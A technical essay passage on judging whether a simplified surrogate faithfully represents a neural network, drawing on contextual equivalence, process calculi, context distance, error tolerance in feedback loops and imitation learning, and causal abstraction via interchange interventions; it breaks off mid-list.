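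A hosted language model's output can vary from run to run even without random sampling. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the batch size affects how the graphics processor splits up long sums. This can change the result because floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), varying batch sizes are the largest source of this run-to-run variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects the more common explanation that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order.

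The reply to a prompt therefore depends partly on what other people are sending to the server at the time. Treating their traffic as part of the input is impractical because nobody could write it down. It is easier to use routines whose results don't depend on the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such routines, and LMSYS built on them for its serving software. With these routines and no deliberate sampling, the model is again a function of its prompt, and agreement on inputs is enough.

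A chatbot's reply depends on earlier messages, so one has to compare whole conversations instead of single messages. Programming languages have a similar problem. McLaughlin and colleagues explain that once programs have state, such as variables they can overwrite, applying a term to arguments no longer covers everything a context can detect. A term may return the right value but leave the wrong number in storage for a later step to read. The appropriate contexts for such languages run the term while the rest of the program waits for its result, so the comparison includes what happens afterwards.

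A context that can read or change the weights breaks the reduction completely. Consider

f′(x) = 2·ReLU(x/2) − ReLU(x − 10),

which equals f(x) for every x, because halving the input to the first neuron and doubling its output cancel out. Engineers often prune networks by setting the smallest weights to zero. If the cut-off is 0.6, pruning leaves f alone, since all its weights are 1 or −1. In f′ it removes the weight of 1/2, which silences the first neuron, so at x = 5 the pruned f′ gives 0 instead of 5. "Prune, then run" is a context that separates two networks with identical behaviour. The surrogate s(x) = x has no neurons at all, so this context isn't even defined for it. The same problem arises for contexts that intervene on a network's internal values.

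Some dialects of Lisp have had operators, called fexprs, that can examine the source text of their arguments instead of just receiving the values. Mitchell Wand showed that if fexprs are added to the lambda calculus, the small language on which functional programming is based, two terms are equivalent in all contexts only if their text is identical except for the names of bound variables. DAY (2012) recounts this result in *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval, like Scheme*. It holds because a context that can read the text of a term can detect any other difference. Similarly, if the contexts for a network may include arbitrary programs that read its weights, only an exact copy of the network is faithful to it, and a copy does not help explain the network.

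### What a deployed model may meet

The easiest class of contexts to write down is an input region. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) defines the equivalence of two networks only relative to a stated input set X. When the inputs are a few numerical features, X can be a lower and an upper bound for each. This works well for a sensor or a loan application, but badly for "photographs taken from a car in daylight", because no one knows how to express that as inequalities on pixels. Researchers often settle for small regions around chosen images. Teuber and colleagues propose using the confidence scores that many classifiers attach to their answers, which lets them give guarantees for much larger parts of the input space.

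Prompts and surrounding software are harder. A fixed program that calls a model is a single context, fully specified by its source code. But most such programs insert text from users or web pages into the prompt, and we can learn little about that text from the code. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes the other extreme, an outsider who can only submit a prompt and a temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) and read the answer. The class of all programs with only this access can be stated in one line. If each call samples independently, the class reduces to every prompt at every temperature, and a surrogate small enough to read is unlikely to match a large language model on all of those. A usable class lies between the two extremes, such as "prompts made from these twelve templates with any English first name in the gap".

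Some feedback loops can be specified exactly, such as the rule "replace x by f(x) + 1" or the software of a thermostat. Others run partly through people, as when a bank's decisions affect who applies next year, and the best anyone can do is model those people. Feedback has to be considered for text generators because generation is itself a loop, in which the software appends each new token to the input. After a few hundred tokens, most of the input is text that a model wrote, and testing a surrogate's next-token predictions on human-written text doesn't show whether it matches the network on such input.

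The last class contains changed versions of the network itself. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* lists fine-tuning, quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision), distillation, new system prompts and further reinforcement learning. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* adds pruning, backdoors and changes to the hardware and software that run the model.

Some of these are easy to specify. A particular quantisation procedure is an algorithm, so one can apply it and look at the result. For its mathematical analysis, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* writes the new parameters as θ₀ + εh, where θ₀ is the old parameters, h is a direction of length 1, and ε is the size of the change. "All changes with ε below 0.01" is then a precise class. But someone who plans to fine-tune a model on data not yet collected has no obvious way to tell whether the result will fall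 in that class. They also can't assume that the effects will be limited to the subject of the new data, since fine-tuning in one domain is known to affect a model's completions in others.

It seems better not to treat fine-tuning as a context, because the fine-tuned model is a different network and the extraction method should produce a new surrogate for it. The original claim then covers one fixed version of the model, and the engineer has to detect when the model changes. This is feasible for a hosted model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* investigates detecting changes from the log probabilities of a single output token on one short prompt. Its reasoning is that changes such as fine-tuning and quantisation typically affect all of a model's weights, so almost any prompt might show a trace of them.

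### How a larger class breaks an equivalence

Faithfulness for a small class of contexts does not always extend to a larger one. Process calculi provide many examples of this failure, even when the processes themselves stay the same.

CCS is an older calculus by Milner in which processes synchronise on named actions. The process a.0 performs the action a and stops. The process τ.a.0 does the same after an internal step τ, which cannot be observed from outside. The two are equivalent under weak bisimilarity, which ignores internal steps. *Concurrency Theory* (Noll and Thiemann, 2025) lists the operators that preserve this equivalence, including running another process in parallel and hiding some actions.

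Choice does not preserve it. The process P + Q behaves as either P or Q, and once one of them acts, the other is gone. Put both processes in the context "[ ] + b.0". The system a.0 + b.0 offers a and b until a partner picks one. But τ.a.0 + b.0 can take its internal step at any time, and then only a is left. A partner that wants b may find that the offer has disappeared. (Gorla and Nestmann give this example with a.τ.0 as the second process, which must be a slip, because no choice context separates that process from a.0.)

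Weak bisimilarity is a congruence in a restricted version of CCS that allows choice only between processes that begin with an explicit action. Gorla and Nestmann consider the translation that maps every process in this version to the same process in full CCS. This translation isn't fully abstract for the usual equivalences, because full CCS has contexts that the restricted version lacks.

They give a second example, in the π-calculus. The process a(x).a⟨x⟩ receives a message on channel a and sends it out again. In the asynchronous version, it is equivalent to 0 because no sender can tell whether its message has arrived. In the synchronous version, a sender can signal on another channel once its message has arrived. This distinguishes the two processes, because the signal appears when the sender runs in parallel with a(x).a⟨x⟩ but never when it runs in parallel with 0.

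Adding delivery receipts to a messaging system would have the same effect, and so can additions to the software around a neural network. A network and a surrogate with equal outputs are interchangeable if nobody measures response time. But if an engineer adds a timer that falls back to a default answer after 200 milliseconds, and only the surrogate responds within that limit, the two can lead to different decisions.

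One response is to strengthen the equivalence until every context in the larger class preserves it. CCS needs only a small change, which Mennicke, in *Concurrency Theory*, describes as making the first move observable. If one process begins with an internal step, the other must match it with at least one internal step. This separates a.0 from τ.a.0, and the resulting equivalence is a congruence for all of CCS. For the timer, strengthening the equivalence would mean counting response time as part of the output, and then hardly any surrogate would pass. The other response is to restrict the contexts.

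### Contexts from the translation and contexts from a contract

The standard example of such a restriction comes from Milner's translation of messages that carry two names into messages that carry one. In the source language, a⟨b, c⟩.P sends the pair b, c along a. The translation creates a private channel d, written (νd), and sends the names over it one at a time:

⟦a⟨b, c⟩.P⟧ = (νd) a⟨d⟩.d⟨b⟩.d⟨c⟩.⟦P⟧

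The sender first passes d along a. The receiver calls it z and then listens on it twice:

⟦a(x, y).Q⟧ = a(z).z(x).z(y).⟦Q⟧

Since nobody else knows d, no other process can interfere with the exchange.

In the source language, a process that sends the pair b, c twice in sequence is equivalent to one that sends two copies in parallel, under almost every equivalence in use. The context "[ ] | a(z)", which receives the private channel and then does nothing with it, separates their translations. The sequential process gets stuck waiting to send b, which the context never receives, so it can't reach its second message. In the parallel process only one copy gets stuck, and the other can still send on a. Preservation therefore fails. A web server that handles requests strictly in turn can get stuck in the same way when a client opens a connection and never reads the reply.

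Yet Gorla and Nestmann report that researchers in the field regard Milner's translation as the natural one. The problem comes from a context that breaks the protocol. Weak full abstraction, a term Parrow introduced in 2008, excludes such contexts, which can be specified in two ways.

One can admit only translated contexts, which are those obtained by applying ⟦ ⟧ to a source-language context. This excludes "[ ] | a(z)", because every translated receiver listens twice on the channel it receives. Or one can express the protocol as a type system and admit every context that obeys it. Quaglia and Walker (1998), in *On Encoding pπ in mπ*, do this for messages of any length. Their types record the state of each private channel: not yet sent, first name due, second name due, or finished. A context that receives a private channel and then never uses it has no valid type. They prove that two well-typed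 source processes are equivalent exactly when no well-typed context separates their translations. Yoshida had proved full abstraction for this translation two years earlier, using more complicated types.

The two restrictions are nearly the same here, because Quaglia and Walker prove their result by matching a well-typed context with a source context whose translation behaves the same way. But Gorla and Nestmann think a result about typed contexts may be more informative, because such a result need not depend on the translation. This difference matters more for networks than for calculi.

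For a surrogate, the counterpart of a translated context is a context that supplies only the kind of input the extraction method relied on. For example, da Silva and Yovine extracted a grammar of balanced brackets from a transformer, using a learner that relied on the network's answers to well-formed strings only. One could therefore call the grammar faithful in all contexts that supply strings the learner would have queried. That may be true, but changing the learner changes the class of contexts, and two extraction methods with different classes are hard to compare. In the worst case, one defines the class as all contexts in which the surrogate matches the network. Every surrogate, even a tree that approves everyone, is then faithful in the class defined for it.

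The counterpart of a type is a contract that someone can state and check without knowing how the surrogate was made. An example is "The caller submits only balanced strings", which a ten-line program can check. Such a contract can allow the same inputs as a restriction chosen to suit the surrogate. For example, the claim about f and s might be limited to the range from 0 to 10 because s fits there, or because the sensor's data sheet guarantees readings in that range. The data sheet gives a reason to expect the condition to hold next year, and the engineer knows to recheck the claim if the company buys a sensor that reads up to 20. I would trust a claim about contexts only if it rested on a contract of this kind.

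A contract helps only if the context satisfies it. A type checker can verify this in advance when it can inspect the context, but much of the software around a deployed model belongs to other people. Bugliesi, Macedonio and Rossi encountered a version of this problem in *Static vs Dynamic Typing for Access Control in Pi-Calculus*. One version of their translation gave each channel a server process to handle read and write requests. A context could create its own channel without a proper server, pass it to a translated process and observe the requests, which let it distinguish the translations of two equivalent processes. They restored full abstraction by adding a proxy, which pairs every name that the processes and the context use with a channel whose server the proxy set up. Contexts can still create channels, but the translated processes no longer interact with those channels directly.

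An engineer can do the same for f and s by adding a wrapper that replaces any input below 0 with 0 and any input above 10 with 10. Behind the wrapper, the network and the surrogate agree on every input, and therefore in every context that only calls them. In the feedback loop, both runs now stop at 11. The wrapper doesn't change what f does, because f already clips its input, but it would change how most networks behave outside the range. For a language model, there is no comparable way to move an arbitrary prompt into the intended class. The wrapper would have to recognise and refuse unsuitable prompts, usually with another trained classifier, which also makes mistakes.

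## Choosing a tolerance for error

A surrogate small enough to read almost never matches its network exactly, so a useful claim has to allow some error. It is better to measure the distance between the two systems and state how large it may be than to call them equivalent whenever their outputs differ by at most some ε, such as 0.01. Being within ε isn't an equivalence relation, because small differences add up. A network that outputs 0.50 is within 0.01 of one that outputs 0.51, which is within 0.01 of one that outputs 0.52, but the first and the last differ by 0.02.

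### Context distance

Crubillé and Dal Lago (2017), in *Metric Reasoning About λ-Terms*, study such a distance for programs that make random choices. Write Obs(C[M]) for the probability of a chosen observation when the program M runs in the context C. The context distance between M and N is

δ(M, N) = sup_C |Obs(C[M]) − Obs(C[N])|,

where the supremum, sup_C, is the smallest number that the difference never exceeds in any context. Their usual observation is that the program stops. For a loan network, it could be that the surrounding system approves the loan. The distance lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 exactly when the two programs are observationally equivalent. Placing both programs in the same context never increases it, which is the counterpart of congruence.

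Full abstraction also has an approximate version. If networks and surrogates share the same contexts, and every network in a class is within ε of its surrogate, then by the triangle inequality the distance between two surrogates is within 2ε of the distance between their networks. For example, if ε is 0.01 and two surrogates are 0.05 apart, their networks are between 0.03 and 0.07 apart. This bound replaces the three-line argument for exact equivalence, but it is useful only if ε is small.

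### How copying enlarges a difference

Let I be a program that always stops, Ω one that never stops, and M one that flips a fair coin to behave like either I or Ω. If a context can run its argument only once, I and M are at distance 1/2. But a context that can copy its argument can run n copies one after another. It always stops with I, and stops with probability 1/2ⁿ with M. The gap approaches 1 as n grows, so the distance is 1. The distance is still 1 if M fails only once in a million runs, though the context needs many more copies to get close to it.

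Contexts that use their argument at most once, known as affine contexts, can't do this. In a companion paper, Crubillé and Dal Lago (2018) prove that simple tests are enough to find the context distance in the affine case. Each test passes the program an argument, passes the result another argument, and so on. The context distance is the largest difference that any of these tests produces.

For contexts that can copy, Crubillé and Dal Lago give two conditions under which the distance collapses, meaning that any two copyable programs are at distance 0 or 1. One is strong normalisation, where every program stops, which they guarantee by restricting the types. They observe whether a program returns "true". Suppose one program does so with probability α and another with a different probability β. A context can run n copies of a program, count the number k that return "true", and then return "true"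 with probability f(k/n), where f is a continuous function with f(α) = 0 and f(β) = 1. As n grows, k/n settles near α or β, so the context almost always returns "false" for the first program and "true" for the second. Every copy must stop, because otherwise the context might never finish counting.

The other condition is that contexts have parallel disjunction, a relative of Plotkin's parallel-or, which runs two programs side by side and continues as soon as either stops. A context can then run many copies of a program without getting stuck on one that hangs. A context that waits for any of n copies to stop never continues when given Ω, but continues with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ when given M. If neither program's probability of stopping is 0 or 1, the context runs n groups of m copies and requires at least one copy in each group to stop. For a program that stops with probability p, this happens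 with probability (1 − (1 − p)ᵐ)ⁿ, which, for suitable m and n, is close to 0 when p is below a chosen threshold and close to 1 when p is above it.

In their general calculus, which has neither feature, the distance doesn't collapse, and copyable versions of Ω and M stay at distance 1/2. A context can distinguish them only by running a copy, and if that copy hangs, so does the context. Running a second copy after the first only adds another chance to hang. More generally, if copies of two programs stop with probabilities p and q, and otherwise behave like I, the distance between the programs is the largest value of |pⁿ − qⁿ|, where n is the number of copies run. For 0.9 and 0.8, the difference is 0.1 with one copy, rises to about 0.27 with six, and then falls.

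### Why networks resemble the collapsing case

These theorems are about λ-calculi and apply to neural networks only by analogy. But a forward pass, which is one computation of a network's output from its input, takes a fixed number of operations, so it always ends. A context can therefore call a network, record the output and call it again without risk of hanging, much as in the strongly normalising calculus. A text generator might never stop on its own, but the software around it normally limits the length of its output.

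Repeated sampling can also amplify small differences between a network with random outputs and its surrogate. Suppose the network approves an application with probability 0.50 and the surrogate approves it with probability 0.51, independently on each call. A context submits the application 100,000 times and accepts if the proportion of approvals is above 0.505. The standard deviation of this proportion is about 0.0016, so the threshold is more than three standard deviations from both 0.50 and 0.51. The context accepts with probability about 0.0008 for the network and 0.9992 for the surrogate, a difference of about 0.998. The difference is about 0.68 with 10,000 samples, 0.08 with 100 samples, and 0.01 with a single sample.

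If the network and the surrogate are deterministic, a context can separate them without copying, using a single input on which they differ. The distance is therefore 1 even for a tree that disagrees with the network on only one applicant in a million. This makes a context distance over all contexts hardly more informative than exact equivalence, so a useful tolerance has to limit what contexts can do.

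### Limiting the number of calls

Suppose applicants arrive at random, so a context can't control its inputs, and the surrogate matches the network on each applicant independently with probability 0.99. The probability that it matches on 100 applicants in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An engineer who needs all 100 to match with probability 0.99 needs a surrogate that differs from the network at most about once in 10,000 calls.

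The same calculation limits how much a context can amplify. As long as every reply matches, the context behaves identically with the network and the surrogate. If each call fails to match with independent probability ε, the observed probabilities after k calls can therefore differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ kε.

This also covers the classifiers with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51, because one can pair their random draws so that each pair of replies matches with probability 0.99. So no context that makes 100 calls can separate them by more than 0.63. The context that counts approvals separates them by only 0.08, because it takes much more than one mismatch to change its decision.

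If the mismatches aren't independent, the bound kε still holds but the exact formula may not. For example, the surrogate's errors might all concern self-employed applicants, who arrive in separate batches. Most batches of 100 would then match completely, and a few would contain many mismatches.

An engineer also has to recalculate a limit on calls when nesting one system in another. If a program calls a subsystem 10 times and the subsystem calls the surrogate 100 times each time, the surrogate handles 1,000 calls. The bound for 100 calls no longer applies, even if the subsystem hasn't changed.

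Cryptographers also limit their contexts. Crubillé and Dal Lago compare context distance with computational indistinguishability, which allows an adversary a small chance of telling a scheme from a truly random process. The standard definition limits the adversary's computing time, since one with unlimited time could break most schemes.

### Approximate bisimulation between networks

All these bounds need a value for the error per call. One way to get it is to build the surrogate by merging the network's neurons and calculate how much error the merging can cause. In process calculi, a bisimulation relates states that can match each other's behaviour step by step. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) defines a version for neural networks, treating each layer as a step.

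The definition groups the neurons in each layer. Two neurons in the same group must have the same activation function, the same bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its weighted inputs), and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. If each input and output neuron stays in its own group, merging every group into one neuron gives a smaller network with exactly the same outputs. In one of Prabhakar's examples, two neurons in the same group always have the same value v. Two neurons in the next layer receive input from them, one with weights 1 and 3, the other with weights 2 and 2. Both receive a total of 4v, so a single neuron with weight 4 can replace them.

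Prabhakar gives an algorithm that finds the smallest network this method can produce, but many networks contain few neurons that match exactly. A δ-bisimulation therefore allows the biases and total weights within a group to differ by up to δ. If two neurons read the same input with weights 0.8 and 1.0, they can merge when δ is 0.2, and the merged neuron can use either weight. There may no longer be a single best grouping. In Prabhakar's example, the second neuron could merge with a third instead, but all three can't merge because the first and third differ by more than δ.

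The error bound grows from layer to layer. For a ReLU network, let a be the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest absolute weight. Let b be the new error that merging can add in one layer, which is proportional to δ. If eᵢ is the bound after layer i, then

eᵢ = 2a·eᵢ₋₁ + b, and so eₖ = b·((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1)

for k layers and exact inputs. (Prabhakar's theorem prints (2/a)ᵏ, but the recursion in the proof gives (2a)ᵏ.) With 50 neurons per layer and weights of at most 0.1, 2a is 10, and after six layers the bound is 111,111 times b. The actual error may be far smaller, but Prabhakar leaves experiments to future work.

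Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, compare only the networks' outputs and ignore the individual neurons. They define the error between a large network and a small one as the largest difference between their outputs on any input in a stated set. They join the two networks into one that runs both on the same input and subtracts their outputs. They then bound the error using a reachability tool, which computes a set containing every output a network can produce.

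They applied this to the ACAS Xu networks, which give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the compressed versions have two hidden layers of 10. To check a safety property of the original, they enlarged the unsafe region by the error bound and tested whether the compressed network could reach it. If it couldn't, the original was safe. This showed that 18 of the 27 networks were safe. Of the nine left uncertain, six were safe and three were unsafe.

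The required tolerance depended on the property. The method settled all the safe networks with an error bound of 0.0254 or less, and none with a bound of 0.0369 or more. Checking the small networks took about 13 seconds in total, compared with 2,238 seconds for the originals. But checking the originals for the nine uncertain cases took about 1,792 seconds, so the overall saving was only about a fifth. These times exclude finding the error bound, which requires analysing a joined network that contains the whole original, so the method makes most sense when one bound can be used for many checks.

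### The sensitivity of the surrounding system

The effect of a 0.01 error in a network's output depends on what the surrounding software does with that output. A function is K-Lipschitz if changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most K times that amount. If the software after the network is K-Lipschitz and the surrogate's output is within ε of the network's, the final results differ by at most Kε. For example, if the software multiplies a credit score by 5,000 to set a loan limit, an error of 0.01 in the score changes the limit by 50.

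A threshold has no finite Lipschitz constant. If the software approves scores above 0.5, the scores 0.499 and 0.501 lead to opposite decisions. But the decision can change only on inputs where the surrogate's score is within ε of the threshold, so one can count those inputs. If 2% of applicants have such scores, at most 2% of decisions can differ.

In a feedback loop, errors can also affect later inputs. Suppose that, from any state the surrogate's run reaches, one step with the surrogate and one step with the network lead to states at most ε apart. Suppose also that the loop containing the network is λ-Lipschitz, so that one step multiplies the gap between two states by at most λ. If the two runs are e apart, they are at most λe + ε apart after another step. Starting from the same state, after T steps the gap is at most

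ε(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵀ⁻¹).

With λ = 0.9, the error bound never exceeds 10ε, however long the loop runs. After 100 steps, it is 100ε with λ = 1 and about 138,000ε with λ = 1.1. The bound fails if the surrogate's run leaves the region where ε applies, as happened in the feedback loop with f and s.

### Compounding error in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning have studied this problem in detail. They train an imitator to copy an expert's actions, such as those of a person steering a robot, and then let the imitator act alone. The expert corresponds to the network and the imitator to the surrogate. A small mistake can take the imitator to a state the expert never visited, where its next action may be worse.

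Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the imitator's expected loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, a result that *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) describes as foundational. To see why, suppose the imitator makes its first mistake with probability 0.0001 at each step, and that a mistake adds a loss of 1 at that step and every later one. Over 100 steps, the expected loss is at most about 0.5. Over 1,000 steps, it is at most about 50, because there are ten times as many chances to make a mistake and each mistake can add loss over ten times as many steps.

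This analysis assumes that the imitator usually chooses exactly the expert's action. That is possible when there are finitely many actions, such as the tokens of a language model, but not when the action is a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that an imitator can get very close to a continuous expert while almost never matching it exactly. They also construct control problems in which the imitator's error on the expert's demonstrations can be small, but when it acts alone it performs worse than the expert by an amount proportional to at least 1.05ᴴ times that error, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

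The physical systems in these problems are stable, meaning the effects of a disturbance die away over time. But the demonstrations don't reveal which of two systems the learner faces, and actions that steady one can destabilise the other. The result covers every learning method that produces a smooth imitator which uses only the current state and whose randomness doesn't depend on that state. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations avoids exponential growth in the worst case. But Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the imitator and the system are stable together, the extra loss is at most a fixed multiple of the error on demonstrations, as in the loop with λ = 0.9.

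People who fit surrogates to networks are usually in a better position than these learners, because they can query the network on any state, including those the surrogate reaches in its own runs. The imitation algorithm DAgger queries an expert in the same way. The negative results matter more to someone who has only logs of a deployed controller.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that don't require further queries. The first is action chunking, in which the imitator chooses several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the state in between. If the system is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the total error is at most a constant times the error on demonstrations, for any number of steps. The second remedy, for systems that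 may be unstable, is to add noise to some of the expert's actions while recording the actions the expert intended, so that the data shows how the expert recovers. Noise seems more suitable for a surrogate, because the controller being explained reacts at every step and a surrogate that used chunking wouldn't.

Work from 2026 gives a less clear picture of chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that chunks of k actions reduce a bound on error growth over H steps from 2ᴴ to the order of (k + 1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and chunks of ten, the bound falls from about 10³⁰ to 10¹⁰, still far too large to serve as a guarantee. A policy that chooses each action from an earlier state, without chunks, achieves the same reduction. In the robot experiments of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), measures against compounding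 error only modestly changed the best number of actions to carry out before looking again. Whether the expert's actions depended only on the current state had a larger effect.

A decision tree that stands in for a continuous controller has finitely many leaves, so it has to round the network's output. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the effect of rounding an imitator's actions grows only polynomially with the number of steps if the system is stable and the policy satisfies a smoothness condition. A finer tree therefore doesn't by itself guarantee a small error over a long run.

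The right tolerance also depends on the equipment around the network. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* analyses robots in which a low-level controller turns the imitator's commands into motor forces. How far errors spread depends on the controller's gain, which sets how strongly it reacts. Retuning the controller may therefore invalidate a tolerance even if the network and the surrogate stay the same.

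### What a tolerance claim must state

To predict what will happen in a larger system, an engineer needs to know the surrogate's error per use, the number of uses and the sensitivity of the context, so a claim like "the surrogate is 99% faithful" is not enough. The claim should also specify whether the error per use is a maximum or an average, and over which inputs. An average can be small even if the surrogate is badly wrong on the few inputs that come up repeatedly in a particular context.

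For example, suppose a surrogate replaces a network that controls a heating system. At room temperatures between 15 and 25 degrees, using the surrogate instead of the network for one step changes the next temperature by at most 0.05 degrees. Each step with the network also shrinks the gap between any two temperatures to at most 0.9 times its size. If a run with the network and a run with the surrogate start at the same temperature, and the surrogate's run stays between 15 and 25 degrees, the two runs never differ by more than 0.5 degrees, however many steps they take. If a new boiler raises the factor from 0.9 to 1.1, the bound after 100 steps is almost 7,000 degrees, even if the error per step is still at most 0.05 degrees.

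## Deciding whether the surrogate must match the network's internals

The contexts considered so far only call the network and use its outputs. A surrogate can match the network in all of them and still compute those outputs in a completely different way. Many researchers who look for circuits want to rule this out, and causal abstraction is the best-developed account of how to do it.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that we already know all the low-level causes in a network, since we have its weights and activation functions. But we lack a description that people can follow, such as a short algorithm, and a reason to believe it describes this particular network. They require the algorithm to predict the effects of interventions. If someone changes a variable in the algorithm and makes the matching change inside the network, both must respond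 in the same way. Researchers can test this much more strictly for networks than for the weather or an economy, because they can measure and set every activation exactly.

On this view, finding information inside a network isn't enough, because the network may not use it. A probe, which is a small model that recovers some quantity from the network's activations, can find a number stored in a neuron even if all the neuron's outgoing weights are zero. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a network in which a probe is misleading in this way. In a talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger goes further, arguing that probes and visualisations won't identify mechanisms and that nearly all of mechanistic interpretability fits within causal abstraction.

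### Three networks that add

The 2021 paper explains the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first computes P = x + y and then adds z. This two-step algorithm is the surrogate, and P is one of its variables. The alignment map pairs internal states of the network with the values of P they stand for.

An interchange intervention tests the hypothesis by mixing two runs. We run the algorithm on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save P = 9. Then we run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace P = 3 with the saved 9, so the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. We do the same in the network by copying the activations that supposedly hold P from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network also returns 12.

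The three small networks of linear neurons below all return x + y + z on every input, so they are indistinguishable in any context that only calls them. The last column shows the result of copying the first neuron's value from the source run.

| Network | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Output after the copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | x + y | z | sum of both neurons | 9 + 3 = 12 |
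| B | x | y + z | sum of both neurons | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| C | x + y + z | x + y − z | first neuron | 15 |

Network A passes with P aligned to its first neuron. Network B fails under every alignment map, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both give its neurons the values 1 and 5, but x + y is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second.

In network C, neither neuron holds P, which is x + y, but half the sum of the two neurons equals P and half their difference equals z. In the base run the neurons are 6 and 0, so P and z are both 3. To change P to 9 and keep z at 3, we set the neurons to 12 and 6, and the network returns 12. So C also passes when the map combines its neurons. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention.

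The general condition compares whole states. Let N_i be the state of the network after an intervention i, and S_j the state of the surrogate after an intervention j. Let τ translate network states into surrogate states, and let ω translate network interventions into surrogate interventions. The surrogate abstracts the network if

τ(N_i) = S_ω(i)

for every intervention i in a stated class. This is a commuting condition, meaning that the order doesn't matter: one can intervene and then translate, or translate and then intervene.

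Digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 inputs, and so a million pairs of base and source. According to the 2021 paper, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two agree on every pair when we swap P and on every pair when we swap z. For larger networks, researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interventions after which the outputs match.

A network can get a perfect score even if the layer being tested hasn't added x and y. Consider a fourth network, with one neuron each for x, y and z and an output that adds them. If we align P with the first two neurons and copy both, the network returns 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. It passes, although this layer hasn't added anything yet. To find out whether a layer has added x and y, we must also test the alternative hypothesis that they are still separate. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions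 of Neural Networks* (2025) does this for a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The hypotheses with separate numbers scored highly in layers 1 to 4, which indicates that the model had not yet started adding there.

The method can also distinguish trained networks that differ in ability. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues trained two language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with many words like "every", "some" and "not". A BERT-based model got 88% right, and an older recurrent model got 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT model partly followed a tree-shaped logical algorithm for the task, while the recurrent model didn't.

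### Interventions as contexts

An interchange intervention is a context that can read and change the network's internal values. It runs whatever fills the hole on one input, saves some internal values, and writes them into a run on another input. The earlier context "prune, then run" was undefined for a surrogate without neurons. An alignment map solves this problem for interchange interventions by giving each one a counterpart in the surrogate.

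If the network and the surrogate give the same outputs after every intervention in the class, then a program that repeatedly chooses inputs and interventions, and reads only the outputs, gets the same results from both. The proof is the induction on calls from the discussion of contexts, except that each call now takes an input and an intervention. This step adapts an argument from programming-language theory, under the same assumptions as before.

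Geiger and colleagues, however, leave the alignment undefined for internal values that no input produces, so interventions that set such values have no counterpart in the surrogate. The remaining interventions are translated contexts in the sense of weak full abstraction, and they have the weakness noted earlier, that the class of contexts depends on the map.

The class should also include interventions on several parts at once. Mueller points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that counterfactual tests can miss causes that are each sufficient alone. Suppose two neurons both fire and the output is 1 if either does. Switching off either neuron alone leaves the output at 1, so a test has to switch off both to show that they matter.

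In *Research agenda*, Jenner reaches a similar commuting condition from a more general idea of computation. A computation has a set of memory states, a rule that takes each state to the next, and ways to load an input, recognise when it has finished and read the output. An abstraction discards some of the information in a state, so it amounts to an equivalence relation in which two states are equivalent if the abstraction doesn't distinguish them. The condition is that equivalent states have equivalent successors.

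Suppose a program adds up a list, and its state is the running total and the numbers still to come. We can keep only whether the total and each remaining number are odd or even, because that is enough to tell whether the next total will be odd or even. But if we keep the remaining numbers exactly and record only whether the total is more than 10, we can't always tell whether the next total will be more than 10. Totals of 2 and 9 would be treated as equivalent, but if the next number is 5, they become 7 and 14, which are on different sides of 10.

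In process-calculus terms, such an equivalence is a congruence for the context "run one more step". Jenner notes the connection with bisimulation. The condition covers all memory states, so it also covers an intervention that overwrites the memory mid-run, provided the abstract state still determines the output of interest.

An abstraction that keeps every detail always satisfies the condition, as does one that treats all states as equivalent, but both are useless. Jenner proposes to exclude them by looking for a minimal abstraction that still predicts the aspects of the output one cares about. He also expects most useful abstractions to satisfy the condition only approximately, which again raises the question of how much deviation to tolerate.

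### When the alignment map does the work

Network B failed because its neurons had lost information. Most large networks lose very little, and then an alignment map can be too powerful. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function on each layer, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under interventions whose values come from running other inputs. They make five assumptions:

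- The inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

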